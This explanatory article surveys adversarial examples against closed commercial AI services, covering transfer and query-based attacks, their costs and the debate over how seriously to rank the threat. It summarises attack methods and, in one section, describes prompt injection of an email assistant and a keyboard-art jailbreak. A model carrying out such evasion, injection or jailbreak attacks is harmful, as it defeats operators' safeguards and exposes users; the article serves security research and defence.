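# Adversarial Examples Against Live Commercial AI Services: Safety Risks and Responses

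## What adversarial examples are and how they reach a closed service

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that an AI system misreads it, usually while a person still reads it correctly. In the textbook case, an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after producing such copies for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point to earlier work, from 2004, on fooling spam filters.

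Much of the early research used models that the researchers could inspect. Customers instead use live services, which are commercial systems reached through an app, a device or a programming interface (API). The operator of a live service keeps its code, parameters and training data secret, so an outsider has only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see the outputs. How much danger adversarial examples pose to the public depends a good deal on how much that secrecy hinders attackers.

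### Why small changes add up

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, give the usual definition in symbols. Write f for the classifier, x for the original input and d for the perturbation, the alteration that someone adds to it. Then x + d is an adversarial example if

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), while ‖d‖ ≤ ε

where ‖d‖ measures the size of the perturbation and ε is a small limit. Some researchers measure size by the largest change to any single value, others by Euclidean distance (square all the changes, add them, take the root). An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack demands one chosen answer, so f(x + d) has to equal a particular label, which is harder. The size limit stands in for "a person would not notice", and it is a rough stand-in: some adversarial examples, such as road signs with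 black and white stickers on them, are plainly visible and simply look harmless.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation, using simple arithmetic, of why a change too small to see can matter so much. Suppose a model computes a linear score by multiplying each input value by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) gives for two well-known networks. With three colour values per pixel, the picture contains 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. For simplicity, suppose every weight is either 0.001 or -0.001.

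Now change every value by 0.01, which is less than three of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Someone who knows the signs of the weights can raise the values with positive weights and lower the others, so that every change pushes the score the same way:

150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5

Random noise of the same size pushes up about as often as down. On average it cancels out, and what is typically left over grows only with the square root of the number of values:

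√150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.004

The deliberate change has nearly 400 times the effect of noise. If the model converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic formula, the deliberate change moves a picture from 50% to about 82%, while noise moves it to 50.1%.

Experiments on handwritten digits show the same gap. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial changes to raise a simple linear classifier's error rate at telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and a small neural network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

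Modern networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the sum to carry over. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also gives the large number of input values as a potential cause. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) found no consensus on the cause, and Vassilev and colleagues mention a rival account in which models rely on patterns that do predict the label but that people don't perceive. The phenomenon is not in doubt, and theoretical work on it continued in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Under any of these explanations, accidental noise almost never changes an input in the harmful direction, so a service can do well on grainy and blurred pictures and still fail when someone deliberately searches for an input that fools it.

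### From upload to action

The f in the definition is only the model. A live service adds steps before and after it, and an altered input has to remain effective through all of them. For example, a photo-sharing site might screen uploads for nudity. Software compresses the picture, crops it to a square and shrinks it to the size the model accepts. The model turns the resulting pixel values into a score, say 0.83 for "explicit". A decision rule compares that score with a threshold the operator picked. The site then publishes the picture, blocks it or passes it to a human moderator.

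The early steps can remove a perturbation. Cropping a picture from 256 to 224 pixels a side discards nearly a quarter of it, along with any changes an attacker made there. One common way of shrinking a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side keeps fewer than one pixel in twenty. Sitawarin and colleagues measured this effect on a public image classifier, using attacks that saw only its labels. Against the model alone, a standard attack needed an average Euclidean change of 3.7, or a little under 0.01 per value if spread evenly over the 150,528 values above. With a single step such as resizing or compression in front of the model, it needed 28.5. Tuning the attack and running it for longer did not close the gap.

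That is a good reason to distrust attack figures from bare models, but it is less reassuring for operators, because the same researchers then built attacks that accounted for the extra step and worked as well as they had against the model alone. The researchers often needed only a few hundred queries to work out which common steps a system used.

Attackers can even exploit the resizing step itself. In an image-scaling attack, they craft a large picture that looks like something else once software shrinks it. The model labels the small picture accurately, but that label is wrong for the full-size picture the service shows its users.

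A wrong output from the model alone (a model-level failure) does not always cause a wrong action by the whole product (a system-level failure). If the site's threshold is 0.8, a perturbation that lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.83 makes the model's output less accurate, but the site still handles the picture the same way. Operators can also have people review the model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that combines several models and sends uncertain cases to security analysts.

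### Two routes to a model nobody can see

With an open model, an attacker can calculate the harmful direction from the parameters. A closed service hides its parameters, so the attacker has to find the direction another way. Researchers have published two general methods.

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the adversarial example on a model they can inspect, then submits it to one they can't. This can work because models trained for the same job tend to have similar boundaries between categories. Success rates vary widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tried examples made for one digit classifier on another, the second model misread from 2% to 87% of them, depending on the pair.

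The attacker needs a model similar enough to the target, some computing power and, at the moment of attack, perhaps a single upload. If no suitable model is available, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker can train a substitute using only the labels the target returns. They used this method in early demonstrations on commercially hosted models. They called the target an "oracle", a term from cryptography for a system that answers queries without revealing how it works.

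Papernot and colleagues found that the type, number and size of the substitute's layers made relatively little difference to the attack. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, say that attacks relying on a local model perform worse when the two models have different architectures, such as a convolutional network and a transformer, or when the data differ. Papernot and colleagues wrote before transformers existed, so the later view is probably the better guide to current services. Targeted attacks transfer less reliably than untargeted ones, and *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) rates transfer as less effective overall than querying the target directly.

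The other route is a query-based attack, in which the attacker sends the service many slightly different versions of an input and uses the answers to work out which alterations push it towards a mistake. This requires no second model, but the attacker does need an account, money for the queries and an operator who fails to notice. Avoiding notice may be the main constraint. Most researchers count the total number of queries, but *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* argues that this is the wrong measure for a filter meant to catch bad material, because each query the filter flags can lead to throttling or a suspended account.

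### What the service gives away

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how much each answer reveals. An attacker who sees a full set of scores can tell whether a tiny change helped or hurt even when the label stays the same, while one who sees only the label learns nothing until it flips. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured the difference in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. They ran targeted attacks on a laboratory image classifier and limited the output they could see to mimic different commercial services of the time.

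| What the attacker sees | Service with a similar output in 2018 | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for every category | Clarifai's nudity detector | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top category and its probability | Google Cloud Vision, which gave scores for its top categories | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | Google Photos, which gave an ordered list of labels | 90% | 2.7 million |

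At the time, Clarifai charged from $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the three attacks would have cost roughly $22, $113 and $6,500 per image. The attack still worked when the scores were hidden, but it was about 300 times as expensive.

These figures are out of date. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues, whose targets included commercial programming interfaces, found that their label-only method beat earlier ones most clearly when queries were limited, by which they mean fewer than 100. Their results aren't directly comparable with those from 2018, because they accepted any wrong answer, while Ilyas and colleagues required a specific one. Still, an attack that needs so few queries might finish before it is detected. A monitor that looks for runs of similar queries, tested in *Enhancing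 Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), took about 20 to 45 queries on average to recognise an attack.

Services differ in how much they show. *How stealthy is stealthy?* notes that computer-vision services often return their top confidence scores, while Liu and colleagues point to commercial systems that withhold them, partly for privacy reasons. Many products don't even reveal a label. For example, a driver sees only that the car braked, and someone who posts a picture sees only that it disappeared an hour later. The attacker then has to guess which component reacted and may wait a long time for each answer, which makes transfer more attractive relative to querying.

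### Neighbouring attacks

News reports often run adversarial examples together with three other kinds of attack. The simplest test is to ask what went wrong and when.

In prompt injection, the model reads its input correctly but follows instructions that an attacker has planted there. For example, an email assistant might process a message with a hidden sentence telling it to forward the user's mail to a stranger, and treat that sentence as an instruction from the user. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the way these systems combine untrusted text with a prompt from a more trusted party. In a jailbreak, the user writes prompts that get a chatbot to bypass its developer's restrictions. Data poisoning happens earlier than either, because the attacker tampers with the training data and so needs a way to reach it. An adversarial example changes only the input and leaves the trained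 model as it was.

Adversarial examples and jailbreaks sometimes overlap. Vassilev and colleagues discuss, among adversarial examples for text, a trick in which a user draws a forbidden word out of keyboard characters and a chatbot then supplies harmful information that it would have refused to give if the user had typed the word normally. The trick is a jailbreak, but its method is close to that of an adversarial example. Multimodal models, which take images or sound as well as text, make such hybrids easier to build. If someone perturbs a photograph so that a multimodal model stops following its rules, the photograph is an adversarial example used for jailbreaking.

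### Where opinion divides

Few researchers dispute that adversarial examples exist or that black-box access can be enough to make them. The debate is about what this means for the public, starting with whether published attacks work on products. Several have worked as proofs of concept, but Sitawarin and colleagues observed that nobody had a good understanding of how such attacks perform on complete systems compared with standalone models.

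A second dispute is about whether criminals use adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning from 2021 to July 2024, yet they say that many of the adversarial-example attacks they describe have appeared only in research settings. Real attackers may have easier methods. Such attacks may also go unreported because someone who slips forbidden material past a detector leaves few traces, in which case the lack of reports is weak evidence that the attacks are rare.

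People also disagree about how often a wrong reading causes harm. Mislabelling a holiday photo is harmless, but misreading a road sign could cause harm if nothing else in the car catches the mistake.

Vassilev and colleagues describe many published defences that fell to adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They add that the more robust methods reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation. Few defences suit an operator who needs to stop every attacker, but more are useful to one who only needs to make the attack harder than the attacker's alternatives.

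## The case that live services are seriously exposed

If operators only have to make adversarial examples harder for attackers than the alternatives, they can leave many weaknesses unfixed. Some security researchers argue that this standard is too low, for four reasons. First, keeping a model secret does little to protect it. Second, different models tend to share weaknesses, so an attacker can prepare on one and strike another. Third, many products depend on a few services, so a weakness in one service affects every product that relies on it. Fourth, defenders have to plan for attackers who have not appeared yet. If all four are true, a lack of reported crime does little to show that live services are safe.

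### The founding demonstrations

The early evidence came from tests in 2016 and 2017. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company whose platform trained classifiers on customers' data. After 36 hours they had a classifier that was about 95% accurate, but they could not see how it worked. It misclassified 84.24% of the 10,000 adversarial examples they made with their substitute method. The rate was still 78.72% when they started the substitute from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After 800 queries to each, models they had trained on Amazon's and Google's platforms misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial examples, respectively.

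These rates are high partly because the task was easy to attack. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, thirty times the change in the worked sum above, although people could still read the digits. Amazon's documentation also indicated that its model was a logistic regression, a simple type that is vulnerable to adversarial examples. In a test on their own computers, the researchers trained a digit classifier on perturbations as large as the attack's, and the success rate of transferred examples fell to 1.3%.

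*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model the vendor had built itself. The researchers did not know the model, its training data or its full set of labels. They prepared altered pictures on public classifiers and submitted them, without first querying Clarifai to build a substitute. For one set of 100 pictures, they used four classifiers at once and aimed each picture at a chosen label. Clarifai gave 76% of these pictures labels unrelated to their real content and 18% labels close to the target. When the researchers used a single classifier, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai labelled one picture of a dog sled, aimed at "rose hip", as "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". Clarifai's labels differed from the researchers' own, so they had to judge closeness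 by eye, and the 18% is a rough figure based on 18 pictures.

Google Cloud Vision gave attackers even less information. It returned at most ten labels per picture, with scores that were not probabilities, and Google published no full list of labels. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) still reports two successful attacks. The service missed a rifle in one altered picture, and in another it labelled a group of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%, though it still listed "snow" at 84%. The research group LabSix offered the pictures for download in its announcement, *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), so that readers could try them on Google's public demo. These two examples prove that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work.

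Only the Clarifai and Cloud Vision tests used the vendor's own product. The MetaMind and Amazon targets were models that the researchers had trained on a hosted platform. Ilyas and colleagues warned in 2018 against treating these results as equivalent, pointing out that the Google service in the 2016 test was the Prediction API, which customers trained with their own data. Cloud Vision was Google's own model, trained on large amounts of Google's data.

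The difference matters because researchers who train the target themselves choose the task and know the data and the categories, and no customer relies on the result. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that they had controlled only "models created for our own account". Their test is good evidence that a business using such a platform would not have got a robust model automatically, but weak evidence about products that the vendor trained. Still, the gap in attack success between the two kinds of target was not enormous. If any wrong answer counts as a success, the closest comparison is 84% to 96% on the researchers' own models against 76% on Clarifai, where the attackers knew much less.

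### Whether secrecy protects a model

Computer security has an old principle against relying on secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Cryptographers still follow this advice by publishing the method and hiding only the key, which they change if it leaks.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They let a defender keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract information about it by querying the system. A cryptographic key meets both conditions, but a trained model probably meets neither. Replacing a model means training another, which is expensive and may bring back the same weaknesses, and every answer the service gives reveals something about the model.

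A model's secrecy can also end all at once if an insider leaks it or someone recovers it from a device that runs it, as Papernot (2018) noted in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*. Even without a leak, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted one complete layer from two OpenAI language models through ordinary API access, for under $20. They estimated that extracting the same layer from a larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, would cost under $2,000. One layer is only a small part of a model, but OpenAI had not meant to reveal it.

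Still, the principle does not carry over completely. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, defend it but concede that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack. They object to using secrecy as the main protection. Cryptographers can easily avoid this, because a good cipher stays strong after publication as long as its key stays secret. Image classifiers have no equivalent of the key, and someone who has the parameters can usually calculate an adversarial example directly. AI providers therefore depend on secrecy more than cryptographers do, as the 2018 price comparison suggests. Hall and colleagues add that publishing the measure a system optimises can make the system less useful, because people start to game it, a problem they think has no good parallel in security.

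Secrecy may also do active harm. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) built a game-theoretic model in which hackers choose which systems to examine. Closed systems cost more to examine. Malicious hackers tend to gain more from finding a flaw, so they are more willing to bear that cost, while honest hackers tend to choose open systems. Park and Park proved that, with enough hackers and at least some honest ones able to examine open systems at no cost, malicious hackers are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

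The proof concerns who finds a flaw first, which matters because an honest finder reports the flaw and somebody fixes it. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary software but doubtful for adversarial examples. If a researcher reports one altered picture, the provider can block it, but countless others will still work. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than computer security, mainly because vulnerabilities in both AI and biology are hard to fix. Kerckhoffs' principle seems sound as a way to test a model, by assuming the attacker knows everything and checking which defenses still work, but it is a much less convincing reason to publish one.

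### Whether different models share weaknesses

Adversarial examples can transfer between models, so an attacker may not have to query each service separately. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a companion to the MetaMind study, extended the substitute method to several types of classifier, including some that are not neural networks. The substitutes could stand in for every type in the study except decision trees.

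Liu and colleagues' 2016 experiments help explain both the success and its limits. They mapped the area around a test picture for five public classifiers and found that the boundaries of the correct label lined up closely. The labels beyond those boundaries differed, so examples built to get a chosen wrong label from one classifier seldom got it from another (at most 4% did). When they built the examples using four classifiers, between 11% and 46% got the chosen label from the fifth, depending on which one they held back.

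A more exact account of when attacks transfer comes from Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Suppose a network first turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and then computes its output as a weighted sum:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network can compute exactly the same outputs while holding its representation in rotated form. Any change to x then affects both networks equally, so the attack transfers perfectly. But suppose someone calculates the most harmful change to the first network's representation and applies it to the second's. If the rotation is random, the change pushes the second output the wrong way half the time, and the average size of its effect, as a share of the effect on the first network, is about

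√(2 / (πH))

For a representation of 1,000 numbers, that is about 2.5%.

This may weaken the premise even though an outsider can only change the input, because many multimodal models attach an image encoder, a component that turns pictures into numbers, to an existing language model. Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture then acts on the language model more like a change to its internal representation than like ordinary input. This would explain why two earlier studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks between such models. Text jailbreaks did transfer in Gupta and colleagues' own tests, though the success rate of a single jailbreak could range from 0% to 100%, depending on the receiving model.

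An attack's success also depends on the encoder. In a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), an attack that succeeded 82% of the time on one widely used encoder, CLIP, succeeded 39% to 52% of the time on three others, though even 39% may be enough for an attacker. Pictures altered to pass for other pictures, as opposed to image jailbreaks, still transfer to recent products. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Models therefore share weaknesses often enough to give an attacker decent odds, but success against a particular service isn't guaranteed.

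### One service behind many products

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) compares a flaw in a widely used model to a faulty part used in many cars or airplanes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) noted that hundreds of applications already relied on OpenAI's GPT-3. If a marketplace and a school app both send pictures to one vendor's filter, a picture that gets past it may get into both.

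Researchers call this kind of dependence "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group of decision-makers can do worse overall by sharing one algorithm, even when that algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. Their result is about decisions such as hiring and does not involve an attacker, so it supports the security argument only indirectly.

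*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) directly measures shared exposure to attack. For a pool of M models, it finds k, the smallest number of different altered inputs that together fool a chosen share of the pool. The score is k/M, so a low score means that a few inputs are enough to fool that share. For example, if the pool has 20 models and the chosen share is 85%, the inputs must fool 17 models. The score is 0.05 if one input fools all 17, and 0.85 if each model needs its own input.

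In one experiment, researchers further trained 20 digit classifiers of varied design on labels from a single "teacher" model. The number of inputs needed to fool 85% of them fell substantially, yet each model on its own was about as easy to fool as before, so a company that tested only its own model would have missed the change. The researchers also found lower scores in pools of models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus than in the pools those models came from. This matters because products from different vendors can derive from the same model. However, the attackers in these experiments could inspect every model, so the scores measure how far weaknesses overlap, not what an outsider could achieve.

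Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the general worry. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a quick analogy with crops should not convince anyone, and that a single system combining several algorithms can do at least as well as using them separately. They too discuss hiring and lending, but their argument partly applies to security. A central provider can watch for suspicious queries in one place, and an improvement to its model reaches every customer at once. Customers also add their own resizing, thresholds and human review, so an input that fools the shared model won't necessarily fool every product. Shared dependence makes a successful attack worse without making success more likely on any given product. Even *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) cautions that its attack rates do not show that every unseen model or application is equally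 vulnerable.

### Planning for attackers who have not appeared

Security engineers often start from the principle that a defender has to cover every line of attack while an attacker needs only one, which *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) calls the Fortification Principle. Timing puts the defender at a further disadvantage. Papernot noted in 2018 that an attacker has much less work to do when the defender has to commit first, and a provider commits whenever it releases a model.

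Ordinary testing is a poor way to measure this danger. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 paper gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. Testing it on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. An attacker who searches deliberately may be much more likely to find one.

Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to come, though, on the condition that they benefit when the system misbehaves. Papernot likewise recommended comparing the cost of getting round a protection with the resources of a likely attacker. It makes little sense, he wrote, to design CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots) that defeat machine learning when people will solve them cheaply by hand. Those who consider the threat a low priority build on the same point, that attackers will use an easier method if they have one.

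That reply is weak because the cost of an attack can change, and the number of queries an attack needs has already fallen since 2018. A provider that relies on the current cost may have customers who cannot switch quickly when attacks become cheaper. Waiting for the first real attack is probably fine for a service that tags holiday photos, but it is a much worse plan for a filter that thousands of sites share or a system whose first serious failure could injure someone.

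## The case that the threat is a low priority

Security teams cannot prepare for every possible attack, and many give adversarial examples a low priority. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) defend that choice in detail in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. (A gradient shows which small changes to an input will change a model's output most.) The group includes academics as well as employees of Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, an AI security company. They argue that attackers care about cost, and that a model is only one part of what an attacker has to beat.

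### Attackers take the cheapest way in

An attacker with enough resources can get through any defence. A defence makes the attack take more time or money, or raises the chance of getting caught, but it also uses the defender's resources. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want designers to start by weighing what an attacker would gain against the time, money and danger involved, which gives a rough idea of how likely the attack is. The designer then judges the risk from the attack's likelihood and the damage it would do, and builds a countermeasure only if the risk justifies the resources needed. On this reasoning, even a very damaging attack can rank low if criminals have a faster, less expensive or safer way to do the same damage.

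Staff at the antivirus company Sophos made this argument on Twitter in July 2022. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, asked why his team should prioritise adversarial examples when plenty of more common attacks already got past detectors. He said that building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern took more effort than calculating the alteration. Berlin bet that if someone used most published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher in the field, replied that his group had only meant to show that some ways of detecting malware are much less secure than others, not to beat a complete antivirus product.

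Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides were partly right but had different attackers in mind. Berlin was thinking of mass attacks, while many research papers assume a subtle attacker. Blocking an attack within hours works well against someone who needs thousands of successes but does little against someone who needs only one.

Company priorities are a poor measure of danger to the public, because a company can sensibly rank a threat low when its customers bear the losses. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a hypothetical vendor whose malware detector misses a piece of ransomware. The customer pays the ransom, and the vendor loses very little because its contract or insurance covers the fault.

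### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, describe four layers of defence against a spammer who tries to post a pornographic picture with a link on Facebook. Researchers have usually imagined that a single classifier inspects the picture and that the spammer can see the result.

The first layer, automation, checks whether a script or bot is performing the action, which blocks attackers who send many queries in a short time. The access layer checks whether the poster obtained the account or permission legitimately, since fake and hijacked accounts cause most abuse. The activity layer looks for behaviour that differs from an ordinary user's, such as how fast the account acts and how it connects to other accounts. Only the last layer, application, examines the content itself, using the kind of nudity or hate-speech classifier that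 researchers typically attack.

A layered defense gives query-based attacks little useful feedback. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer acted. The picture may have fooled the classifier while the account looked fake, in which case altering the picture further won't help. The layers also share information. If an account looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, Facebook may lower the number of actions it allows. A separate step then chooses the response, which could be a ban, a removal, a CAPTCHA or no immediate action, and the same picture can get different responses on different occasions.

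The layers are well suited to stopping spam because each post earns very little, so spammers have to post a lot, which exposes them to the first three layers. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that a patient spammer who imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch, but they expect few people to make that effort for so little money.

This account is convincing for spam but less so for other abuse. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach the last layer to be small in scale and to come from real users. Someone with a genuine account who wants to post one abusive picture passes the first three layers without trying, and a transfer attack may need only one upload. That leaves the content classifier as the main automated obstacle. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how the system works but do not report how often altered pictures get through it, and they warn that a complex system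 is not necessarily robust.

### What published attacks leave out

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They found that 89% considered only deep learning (neural networks with many layers), although many companies use simpler methods. The tests used images in 63% of the papers, while 5% of the papers dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Nearly 80% attacked a model without the processing steps that surround it in a product, and 27% never mentioned cost.

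Only 20% of the papers experimented on real systems, and that figure overstates how many tested commercial products because it also counts papers that attacked popular open models.

These numbers show that the research was a poor guide to live services, but they do not show that the services were safe, because attacks that nobody tried might have worked. The research was also changing. Fewer than 30% of the 2019 papers measured the cost of an attack or defence in some way, compared with more than 60% of papers from the next two years.

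*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports a newer count of 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among those cited in 16 academic reviews. Zhang argues that researchers judge the two kinds of work by different standards. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold up against many attackers. If so, the literature makes attacks look more severe than they are, as sceptics suspect. Companies also tend to keep their defences private, so services may be better protected than they look. Zhang concludes that the field should reward defence work more, not that the threat deserves less attention.

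### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build and run AI systems have mostly found little concern about adversarial examples. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), most participants in a 2020 study of 28 organisations worried about data poisoning and paid less attention to other threats, including adversarial examples in the physical world. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, reports that a 2021 study found low security awareness among 83 practitioners. Apruzzese and colleagues use the question "Why do so?" to sum up the general reaction to defences in another 2022 study.

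Later surveys have found much the same. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems and so has a reason to point out neglect, surveyed 150 security and data science leaders. Only 14% of IT leaders said their companies were planning and testing for adversarial attacks, according to BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* (2024). The latest AI survey by the SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, drew on 536 responses. Asked how their priorities had moved over the past year, 63% of security leaders said towards using AI for defence and 16% said towards protection from AI-enabled threats. However, that question was about attackers who use AI, which is a different problem from attacks that fool AI systems.

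Low concern among practitioners is good evidence of low danger only if they understand the danger. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that professionals with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. The survey had only 12 respondents, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier studies, in which many practitioners did not know enough about these attacks to rank them.

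*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 271 practitioners about what outsiders could do with their models. Of these, 48.1% said outsiders could not query the model at all, but 34.6% gave outsiders the access that a black-box attack needs. About 15.5% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that many published attacks required.

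Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume too much access. They also calculated that an attack needing fewer than 100 queries could reach between 28.8% and 44.4% of the models in their sample. The share is probably higher among live services, because the sample included many models that outsiders cannot access. Respondents who knew more about AI security did not allow noticeably less access, so open access to a model is not good evidence that someone had considered the risk and judged it small.

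### Whether most applications need robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies should not yet build robust models, meaning models that an attacker cannot easily fool. In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 paper from the AI, Ethics, and Society conference, they accept that the attacks are real but say that robust models are expensive and less accurate, and that companies can often reduce the risk in other ways. For example, a company can require a credit card to open an account, add hand-written rules, retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, or have people check a random sample of its decisions.

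They set out the trade-off in a simple model. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The expected cost per input is then

ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

In each line, the first term covers normal inputs and the second covers attacks. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. Both assumptions favour robustness. If the two kinds of error cost the same, the models break even when

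z = pA

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means staying above 94.05%. This threshold ignores the computation needed for training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily be 100 to 1,000 times greater for a robust model. They also write that robustness is most worthwhile when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their formula implies the opposite. It sets the acceptable loss by multiplying the share of attacks by the ordinary model's accuracy, so a more accurate model allows a larger loss.

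The result depends heavily on a successful attack costing the same as an ordinary error, which Raff and colleagues say is unrealistic. If a lender approves a loan by mistake, an honest customer may return the money, while a fraudster may have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose about 8.7 percentage points of accuracy, instead of 0.95, and still be worth using. Robustness is harder to justify when attacks are rare. If one input in a million is an attack and robustness lowers accuracy by five points, a successful attack has to cost about 56,000 times as much as an ordinary error. That ratio is implausible for holiday photos, but perhaps not for a system in which most errors are harmless and a successful attack could kill someone.

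The model also holds p, the share of attacks, constant, which may be its biggest weakness. An attacker who finds an input that works will probably reuse it and may pass it on to others, so p could jump soon after a company decides it is too small to matter.

Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for targets such as banks where a successful attack pays well, and for companies whose models customers build into their own products. The last exception covers vendors whose image filters are used by many websites. Most applications may not need a robust model, but much of the public's exposure may come through the few that do. In their table of risks, they also rate black-box evasion, which many live services face, as "realistic", the category in which they call a robust model an important defence. Their title is therefore stronger than their analysis supports.

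### If attacks become cheaper

Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, adversarial examples will eventually become the easiest way to attack it, and they recommend at least including robustness in the long-term plan. The fall in query numbers since 2018 matters less if Berlin is right about engineering, because fewer queries do not make a reliable tool easier to build. But researchers increasingly publish their code. About a quarter of the 2019 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed came with public code, compared with about 65% of the 2021 papers. A criminal who downloads a working attack can skip some of the engineering, though adapting it to a live product may still take most of the effort.

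A low priority ranking can go out of date within two years, as ordinary software flaws show. In 2024, the security company Orca found that only 0.2% of its alerts about vulnerabilities in AI software concerned flaws with a publicly available exploit (a ready-made way to use the flaw). By 2026 the figure was 50.1%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The threat from adversarial examples may not change in the same way.

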